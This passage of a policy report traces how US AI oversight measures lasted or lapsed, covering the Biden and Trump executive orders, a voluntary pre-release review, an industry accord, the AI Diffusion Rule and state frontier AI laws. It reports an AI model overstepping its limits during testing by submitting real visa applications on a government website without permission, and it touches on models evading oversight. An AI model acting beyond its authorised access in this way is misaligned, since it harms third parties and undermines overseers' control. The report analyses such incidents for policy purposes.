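The health review best explains why the administration did not choose a weaker limit, because the new evidence made arsenic look more dangerous. The review does not explain why the limit stayed at 10 instead of falling further, but cost probably mattered. Public reaction also limited Whitman's options, since both houses had voted before the reviews were finished. She told USA Today, in an interview quoted in The Driller's *Congress Votes for Arsenic Standards*, "Politically, if I'd been smart, I would've never changed it." She also could not simply have gone back to 50, because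 Congress had ordered the EPA in 1996 to issue a new standard.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules forbid internet providers from blocking lawful content or discriminating against it. The FCC adopted such rules in 2015, under President Obama. To do so, it had to classify internet access as a telecommunications service, a heavily regulated category, and industry groups sued. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rules because courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

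The Trump administration inherited the rules in January 2017, and the FCC repealed them before the end of the year. It returned internet access to the lightly regulated category of information services, and the D.C. Circuit again deferred to the agency. Just before the vote, the Program for Public Consultation's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality* reported that 83 percent of 1,077 registered voters opposed the repeal, including 75 percent of Republicans. Respondents had first read a short briefing and arguments on both sides, so the poll measured what voters thought after considering the question, not how many would have raised it with their representatives.

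President Biden told the FCC to restore the rules soon after taking office. But supporters lacked a majority on the commission until the Senate confirmed Anna Gomez in September 2023, according to Brownstein's *Sixth Circuit Blocks Net Neutrality*. The FCC finished the new rules in April 2024, more than three years into Biden's term. In July, ten days before most of them would have taken effect, a federal appeals court put them on hold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025).

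The same court struck the rules down on January 2, 2025. By then the Supreme Court had decided *Loper Bright*, so the judges no longer had to defer to the FCC, and they held that internet access is an information service. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) quotes their statement that the ruling would "end the FCC's vacillations". Trump returned to office 18 days later and never had to decide whether to keep the 2024 rules. Some states, including California, Washington and New York, still have their own rules. The FCC probably cannot override them, because courts have held that it may not displace state rules where it has no power to regulate.

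The 2017 repeal of net neutrality is useful to compare with the lead and arsenic cases because the government was then free to keep or repeal the rules. The biggest difference is probably that the regulated companies did not want the rules. Internet providers challenged them in court in 2015 and again in 2024, while some of the largest refiners had defended the lead limits. Providers also complied mostly by not interfering with traffic, so they had no expensive equipment that would lose value after a repeal. And the dispute was largely about how to classify a service, which could not be settled with evidence like the blood tests for lead or the cancer studies for arsenic.

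### The rules nobody fought over

All three cases are famous because people fought over them, so they are weak evidence of how often governments keep rules they dislike. When an agency leaves a rule alone because its staff are busy with other work, usually no lawsuit, vote or newspaper story records it. This may well be the most common way such rules survive. For example, most of the agencies that President Trump told in 2025 to put expiry dates on their rules had not done so a year later.

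Studies that follow every program or order of a certain type avoid much of this problem. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked all the federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that changes in the party makeup of Congress strongly affected how long programs lasted and how much money they received. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) studied executive orders issued since 1937 and found that politics affects their survival too.

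These results apply only loosely to AI safety rules. Federal programs often pay people who will defend them, whereas a safety rule imposes costs on companies and spreads its benefits thinly across the public. A rule's survival also doesn't show whether officials enforce it.

### Which causes apply to AI safety rules

New evidence could persuade a government to keep an AI safety rule it had opposed, but such evidence is harder to get than it was for lead. Officials in 1982 could measure the lead in people's blood and watch it fall as refiners used less. Many AI safety rules aim to prevent rare disasters, and a few years without one do not prove that a rule is working. ONC already cites a lack of proven benefit as a reason to drop the model cards for health software. The reports on serious incidents that California must publish from 2027 may provide better evidence.

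Even a new rule can be hard to repeal. The arsenic limit had not yet taken effect when Whitman suspended it, but scientists had been studying the danger for decades. Rules on frontier AI have neither a long enforcement record nor decades of research behind them.

Past spending on compliance will probably protect AI rules less than it protected the lead limits. Refineries could not recover the money they had spent on new equipment. An AI developer that must publish a safety framework complies mainly through staff time, testing and paperwork, most of which it can cut back if the requirement is repealed. Companies would have a stronger interest in keeping a rule that had forced them to build expensive security systems.

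Companies that benefit from a rule could have more influence in AI than they did in oil refining. Large refiners objected to exemptions for small ones, and California's SB 53 similarly exempts smaller frontier developers from publishing a safety framework. A large developer that already complies might ask a new government to extend that duty to its smaller rivals instead of repealing it. The United States had 324 refineries in 1981, according to Newell and Rogers, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the whole industry's position could change if one or two of them began to support a rule. Having so few companies also makes it easier for them to oppose a rule together.

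Public reaction is a less dependable protection for AI oversight rules. A duty to publish a testing plan is technical and its benefits are remote, so the public is less likely to defend it than a limit on arsenic in tap water, which anyone can understand. The net neutrality poll suggests that even broad agreement may not save a rule if the government is willing to ignore public opinion. A serious AI accident could change this quickly, especially if it happened soon after a government had weakened the rule meant to prevent it.

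The work of writing a replacement can discourage a government from repealing an AI rule, which helps explain why the duty to supply model cards outlasted Biden's AI order. But a government can avoid that work by leaving the rule on paper and not enforcing it, as the Commerce Department did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

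## AI requirements that rest on presidential orders and statements

A president can place demands on AI companies by signing an order, making a voluntary agreement with them or telling them what the government expects. The next president can drop these demands just as easily, unless an agency has turned them into rules under its own legal powers. The parts of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, fared very differently after President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Most of Trump's own demands on AI companies in 2026 have equally weak legal support.

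### What lapsed with Executive Order 14110

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and it gave tasks to agencies across the government. By the end of 2024, his administration reported that agencies had met every deadline except a few that fell in 2025, according to Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). But agencies could often complete a task by publishing a proposal or a memo rather than a binding rule.

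The order's strongest demand on developers was that they report to the Commerce Department. Companies would have to disclose any plans to train the most powerful models or acquire large computing clusters, as well as the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense.

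The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to establish this reporting in September 2024, more than ten months after the order, and did not finish it before Biden left office. Trump's freeze on pending rules then stopped it, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation explains in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* Some Republicans in Congress had already objected to using a defense production law to require the reporting. The freeze also covered a January 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models on the companies' computers.

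The new government did not have to repeal either proposal. If the bureau had completed the reporting rule by the spring of 2024, Trump's officials would have needed a new rulemaking to remove it, while Congress could have used the Congressional Review Act to cancel a rule completed that autumn. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order the same reporting if Congress keeps renewing the law.

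### What the budget office rewrote

Biden's order also led to two memos from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The first, from March 2024, set out how agencies should test and monitor the AI they use and limit its risks, with stricter practices for systems that affect people's rights or safety. The second, from October 2024, covered how agencies buy AI. Three days after taking office, Trump gave the budget office 60 days to revise the memos.

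The office replaced both memos in April 2025 with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. The new memos put more weight on speed and merge the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact" AI. But agencies still have to test such systems before using them, assess their effects and monitor them afterwards. They had a year to put these practices in place.

The guidance survived in this form partly because a 2020 law requires the budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The new government could change the content but could not lawfully leave agencies with no guidance. The memos bind agencies, not private companies, but a company's contract to sell AI to the government may include the same requirements.

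### What stayed in place

The Commerce Department used its existing powers to set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Biden's officials announced the institute the day after he signed the order, and many people assumed that the order had created it. The institute survived the revocation because its legal basis was separate from the order. ARI correctly predicted that it would at least be renamed.

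The Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) shows. Its main job is still to evaluate frontier models under agreements with developers, but it cannot restrict a model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director.

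Finished technical guidance also outlived the order. For example, revoking the order did not withdraw NIST's profile on the risks of generative AI. The profile is voluntary, and a company that had built its internal testing around it had no reason to stop.

Trump revoked only the orders he named. Two orders that Biden signed in January 2025, on AI data centers and on cybersecurity, stayed in force at first. Trump amended the cybersecurity order that June and revoked the data center order in July.

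Whether each part survived depended mainly on whether anything besides the order supported it. The duty to report on frontier models, probably the most important part for AI safety, had no finished rule to support it and disappeared. HTI-1, the health software rule based on an agency's statutory powers, remained binding.

### A voluntary review before release

The administration began moving back towards oversight in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, Trump told agencies to design a voluntary review for such models.

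Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the order sets no criteria. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* attributes the cut to a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

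The order gives neither the government nor developers much to enforce. It cites the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws in general, without naming a statute that supports the review. Under Section 5(c), as printed in the Federal Register, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not use it to sue if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

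Agencies reportedly completed the review framework in early August, but the administration did not publish it. According to an Axios report relayed in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), the framework is classified, remains voluntary and exempts open-source models. On October 13, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or who may read it.

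### Whether the review amounts to a license

Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading the review as a license, which would normally require a company to get official permission before it acts. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the government has created a licensing system anyway. In his view, no single step creates a license, but officials now set the standard a model must meet, influence who gets the model first and decide when the public can have it.

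Conner's best evidence for government control over timing is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, OpenAI limited the model to selected partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

In mid-July the government reportedly extended its control over early access to the newest models. Two people told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies and organizations could use them, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report.

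These requests carry the threat of an export-control directive like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on June 12. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If that account is accurate, the government used a binding power after failing to get voluntary cooperation, and other developers could conclude that they risk the same response if they refuse. Mondaq's *License To Model* likewise describes a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

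Export law is the only legal authority the government is known to have cited for restricting a model in this way. Under that law, sharing technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which is why the directive could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department has controlled exports of encryption software for decades. The Atlantic Council objects that export controls on AI usually target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, whereas this directive cut off a whole service for every foreign national. Officials cited no legal authority for the request to OpenAI.

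The comparison with a license has weak points. The government acted against Anthropic after the company had released Fable 5, so the directive was closer to a product recall than to a refusal of permission. If open-source models are exempt, a developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights. The public evidence comes mostly from two companies over about six weeks. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits.

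The review is a license in practice if a developer cannot refuse it and still release its model. No company has publicly tried to do both since June, and the Anthropic episode gives companies good reason not to. This supports Conner's description of the effect but does not prove that the government would punish a refusal.

Heath (2026) raised the problem four days before the directive, arguing in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Courts can still limit such discretion when a company sues. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and by early September a court had struck down the blacklisting, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). But courts have nothing to review when a developer accepts a request.

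### The September accord

In mid-September 2026 Trump told a technology conference that fears about AI were "all a hoax", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. On September 29 he signed a one-page safety accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

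The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, including for attempts to hack other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor

Trump called the AI Responsibility Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Its text says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Biden obtained similar voluntary promises from AI companies in July and September 2023.

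The accord became more specific after a meeting on December 3. The White House said the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, whereas the September text gave them nothing to check.

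On the day he signed the accord, Trump issued Executive Order 14434, which directs the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The change does not apply to existing rules, contracts or laws. The order asked officials to draft a definition for Congress within 60 days, and until Congress passes one, only the older term has a meaning in federal law. Anyone searching government records for AI enforcement after September 2026 has to look for both terms.

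### The demand to report incidents

The administration used its firmest language in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had used a real government website without permission. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department site and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

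Anthropic disclosed an AI incident to the State Department on October 8. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced on October 4, said that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, citing Axios). Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

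The demand softened within a week. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. On October 16, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, the ninth of which is to notify the government.

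The October practices define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. If an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it does not count. The practices also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A later government could copy these definitions into a binding rule.

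After issuing warnings, the task force advised agencies in November to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Bloomberg presented this as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. But Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief as meant for companies whose defenses AI attacks overwhelm. The difference matters because shielding a developer whose model broke into a bank would be much more controversial than shielding the bank.

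Michael was still working on reporting standards on November 12, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. By mid-November the administration had not announced a mandatory reporting requirement. Companies may have reported incidents anyway since October, but the government's stated position did not match its legal instruments, and it had announced no penalty against any company for late reporting.

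Congress could create the missing duty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft bill from June 2026, would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to designate the models and companies it covers. Those companies would have to report incidents to the Commerce Department.

### The Federal Trade Commission's older powers

The FTC can act under powers that long predate these initiatives. Days after companies signed the September accord, it took steps toward legal action against AI companies over the safety of their products, according to Shorouk News. The commission can compel companies to hand over documents and testify before it decides whether to bring a case.

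The FTC's main tool in such cases is the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. This law does not require a developer to test its models or report incidents. But a company may be deceiving customers if it tells them its safeguards work when it knows they do not. A product may be unfair if it causes serious harm that customers cannot avoid. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It can seek an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and then penalties if the company breaks the order.

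The same law could give the September accord some force. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it could make the same argument against a company that advertised an independent safety audit it never had. The FTC would still have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

A company that ignores an FTC demand can end up in court, unlike one that ignores a White House request. But the commission is not independent of the president. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can remove him at will. Legal action over product safety would also be somewhat at odds with the task force's November advice to treat companies that report incidents more leniently.

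On November 5 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, also under existing laws. When asked, department prosecutors should notify the task force before they bring charges or settle such cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The founding memo emphasizes misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, so it is unclear how much attention the task force will give to developers' own safety failures.

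### What a successor would inherit

A successor who wanted to continue these demands would find usable legal powers behind only two of them.

| Demand of 2026 | Published text | Power to compel | What the next government would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | The order, but not the framework | None in the order | A revocable order and a classified test |
| Export controls on a released model | No general rule | Yes, under export law | The legal power and a precedent for using it |
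| September accord | One page | None directly | Company promises, plus any auditors and committees still in place |
| Incident reporting | Voluntary practices | None named | Definitions and perhaps a reporting channel |
| FTC action on product safety | An old statute | Yes | The legal power, plus any evidence, open cases and orders |

A president who opposed AI oversight could end most of these requirements without repealing anything. Officials could stop asking for early access, let the accord's meetings lapse and close any investigations. A company would have trouble even proving that the policy had changed, because much of it was never published.

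A president who favored oversight would have to rebuild much of it. The classified test and staff who know how to run it would remain. But White House files go to the National Archives at the end of an administration, while agency files stay with the agency. New officials might therefore have more trouble finding a record of how White House staff asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 than finding the Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic.

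A president who wants control over particular companies, however, has a precedent to follow. The government has shown that it can take a popular model offline within hours and then negotiate privately over its return. A successor could do this again, for good or bad reasons, and the withdrawal of the June directive does not prevent that.

The Atlantic Council wants Congress to give the power to suspend public access to AI models a firmer legal basis, but also to limit it. Before suspending access to a model, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The Council also wants to separate the office that evaluates models from the one that enforces restrictions, and it warns against basing the threshold for review on information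 that companies volunteer. Otherwise, a developer could have its model suspended because it reported a problem, which might discourage other developers from reporting theirs.

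## The AI Diffusion Rule: in force and unenforced for 18 months

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before leaving office. The Trump administration left the rule in force but unenforced until November 2026.

### What the rule required

American exporters already needed licenses to send advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries. The Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement to the whole world, sorted countries into three tiers and set different limits for each. One of its exceptions let a customer receive small orders without a license, up to a yearly total of 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), the government's measure of a chip's computing power. The White House equated this to about 1,700 advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

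The rule also added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, according to its abstract in the Federal Register. Developers would have needed authorization to send those weights abroad. Companies also had to treat some training of such models as a warning sign and check whether the resulting weights could lawfully go to their destination.

Although the rule took effect immediately, companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it and until January 2026 for the rest. The new administration therefore had almost four months to act before anyone could break the main requirements.

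### The press release

The Commerce Department announced on May 13 that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who leads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had given instructions not to enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau promised to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and to issue a replacement later.

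The department published two versions of this announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) points out that the web page "announced" a rescission, while a PDF dated a day earlier "initiated" one. The web page's wording suggests that the rule was already gone, and some journalists understood it that way, as in the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

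The announcement's wording has since changed. GAO quoted a line about "AI innovation", but the copy in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reads "SI innovation", the term President Trump ordered officials to use in September 2026. Anyone studying the government's stated position in 2025 would need an archived copy.

### Why the rescission took so long

BIS removed or suspended other rules much faster. In September 2025 it rescinded a Biden-era rule on firearms exports by publishing a new rule. In November it published a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspending for a year its own recent rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. It could probably have used either method for the Diffusion Rule.

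Disagreement over the replacement may explain the delay. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). The government's regulatory agenda included a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issue a more streamlined framework. BIS withdrew the draft on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

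Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, citing Reuters, reports that the draft would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It would have required operators of clusters with 200,000 or more to invest in American AI infrastructure, and their governments to give security assurances. A US official told Reuters that the proposal had never got past an early draft stage, although BIS had submitted it as a final rule. Tom's Hardware suggests that officials disagreed about how to balance national security against American influence in the global AI market.

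### What lawyers told exporters

The law firm Morrison Foerster warned exporters in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that, despite the press release, the chip controls predating the Diffusion Rule still applied.

One of those older controls was hard to separate from the rule that BIS had stopped enforcing. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even to a subsidiary in Singapore. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its new worldwide license requirement, so an exporter could conclude that BIS had stopped enforcing the 2023 requirement too.

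BIS rejected that reading more than a year later, on May 31, 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that sales to these companies had needed a license throughout. The guidance let data center operators who were otherwise following the rules keep using chips they already had "until further notice". Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) advised companies to review recent sales and consider reporting any violations to BIS themselves.

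John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, supported the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. But in August 2026 he complained that the announcement had left it unclear whether chip manufacturers still had to check certain customers outside China. He wrote in his letter, quoted in House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), that Huawei had used a front company to obtain millions of chip components from the manufacturer TSMC in 2023 and 2024. He asked BIS either to issue guidance or to formally rescind the rule. In a background note on the same page as the letter, the committee says the administration had already rescinded the rule in 2025.

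After GAO's decision in May 2026, Pillsbury (2026) recommended that exporters keep checking transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because the rule was still law. The usual five-year limit on penalties applies to export violations, so the next president could still seek penalties for an unlicensed shipment made in May 2025. Pillsbury thought companies could argue they had relied on the press release, but it did not treat this as a complete defense.

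### GAO's decision of May 2026

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO on November 19, 2025, whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). If it was, Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. GAO answered on May 12, 2026, almost a year after the announcement.

Commerce argued that it had not yet taken any final action, citing a D.C. Circuit test under which an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was unfinished and not yet reviewable under the CRA. But it found that the instruction to enforcement officials was complete, because Commerce had not issued it as a draft or asked for comments. GAO also considered the court test irrelevant, because courts use it to decide when a private party can sue an agency, while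 the CRA concerns Congress's oversight of agencies.

Under the CRA, a rule is roughly an agency statement that applies generally, concerns the future and carries out or changes policy. The announcement fit this definition because in it the department told every company covered by the Diffusion Rule how it would treat that rule from then on.

The CRA exempts statements about an agency's own procedures unless they substantially affect the rights or obligations of people outside the agency. Commerce said it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, and cited earlier decisions in which GAO had applied this exemption. One exempted a Justice Department memo ordering prosecutors to pursue everyone who crossed the border illegally, because the memo left the immigration laws unchanged. Another exempted an Education Department policy that, for 12 months, spared student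 borrowers the usual consequences of missed payments. The borrowers still owed the money, interest kept growing and penalties would resume.

GAO saw the Diffusion Rule differently because Commerce was acting as if the rule no longer existed. Commerce's instruction suspended the licensing and reporting requirements for everyone, and also the exceptions companies could have used. Commerce had also told GAO that nonenforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which undercut its claim that the decision was an internal matter.

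The decision probably leaves agencies an easy way to avoid the CRA. GAO accepts that they may set priorities, so a department could call a rule a low priority, keep the option of bringing a case and never bring one.

GAO's decision had little practical effect. GAO cannot force an agency to submit a rule, and Commerce had not submitted this one when Pillsbury wrote. Warren entered the decision in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. When an agency submits nothing, the Senate has treated that step as starting the period for a disapproval resolution. No resolution appears to have followed, and President Trump could have vetoed one. Even a successful resolution would have cancelled only the announcement. Officials could still have declined to bring cases, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* courts would probably not have intervened. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for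 advanced computing items* (2026) concluded that GAO's finding "does not change the status quo" for companies following the older export rules.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS says it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, which it rescinded through an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Holland & Knight, the interim rule removed the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights, several exceptions, and an approval scheme for foreign data centers.

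The administration had called the Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived," but its rescission left parts of the rule in place. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of a control on some foreign-made chips.

BIS put the new rule into effect without waiting for public comments, which it is accepting until January 19, 2027. If it could have done the same in May 2025, the need for comments does not explain the 18-month delay. BIS could also have rescinded the Diffusion Rule and restored the earlier controls, as it did for firearms, while it prepared a replacement, though it may have wanted the replacement ready first.

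The new rule's main purpose is to restrict remote access to chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in data centers elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review calculates that 758 Nvidia H100 chips would exceed that limit. Data centers already providing that much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

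The new limit is less than half the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders. However, that allowance applied to the chips a customer could receive in a year, while the new limit applies to the computing power that a group of linked data centers provides to restricted companies. WilmerHale expects more companies to exceed the new limit (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

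BIS also claims some of this remote access was already illegal. The 2023 rule required a license for chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now applies those words to data centers that provide most of their computing power to such a company. It says companies in violation should report themselves. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A court may therefore have to decide whether the 2023 wording covered these arrangements, and whether BIS has the authority for all of its new controls.

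### If the government had said nothing

The government changed its stated position 18 months before the legal text changed, and it never began enforcing the rule. A database of regulations would have listed worldwide licensing as in force throughout that time, even though many news readers would have thought the rule ended in May 2025.

Commerce announced its decision, so the public knew the rule was not being enforced. If Kessler had given the same instruction privately, outsiders could have learned very little from the number of penalties. BIS had never enforced the rule, so there was no earlier level of enforcement for comparison.

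The bureau would also have appeared active, because it kept penalizing violations of other export rules. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for shipments to China in 2021 and 2022. In June, Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over shipments to Huawei between 2020 and 2024. With similar delays between violation and penalty, even a government determined to enforce the Diffusion Rule might not have penalized anyone under it before November 2026.

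License applications would have been a better clue. A worldwide requirement should have produced many applications to ship chips to countries where exporters had not needed licenses before. If few arrived after May 15, 2025, exporters were either breaking the rule or had private assurances that it did not matter. Outsiders might also have noticed that BIS published no advice on how to comply. GAO could have examined a secret instruction only if someone in Congress had learned of it.

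Keeping the instruction secret would have been difficult for chips, because so many sellers, buyers and foreign governments needed to know whether shipments could go ahead. It would have been much easier for model weights, because only a few developers had weights that the rule covered, and copying a file to an overseas server leaves no customs record. Outsiders would have had almost no way to tell whether developers were following the rule or BIS was checking.

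## US state AI laws and their separate enforcers

Commerce Department staff were responsible for enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, so the department could stop enforcement with a single instruction. No federal official can give such an instruction about a state law. States have their own legislatures and agencies, and 43 of the 50, including California, New York, Illinois and Colorado, elect their attorney general. The president cannot dismiss these officials or tell them which companies to sue.

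A new president can still affect state laws indirectly. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress can pass a statute that displaces ("preempts") a state AI law. The Justice Department can also ask a court to strike down a state law, and federal agencies can attach conditions to grants. All of these are slower and less certain than telling federal staff to stop enforcing a federal rule. State laws are more exposed when the state itself gets a new governor or attorney general.

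### The frontier AI laws of three states

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required the largest AI developers to hire outside safety auditors and build a way to shut down their models, and would have made their liability for harm clearer. Newsom signed SB 53, by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

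SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose how they manage risks and lets them choose the methods. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. An incident counts as catastrophic if it kills at least 50 people, involves a chemical or biological weapon, or causes theft or damage worth over $1 billion, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Developers must also assess the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*.

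*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach SB 53 takes. Companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their safety practices, and government bodies then check what they disclose. How well this works depends on choices officials make after the law passes, such as how detailed a safety framework must be and which incident reports to examine first. A governor or attorney general who disliked SB 53 could weaken it through those choices.

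New York and Illinois followed California with similar laws. All three states require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). This was also one of the main requirements of SB 1047, the California bill that was vetoed.

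California and New York both rely on the attorney general to seek penalties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
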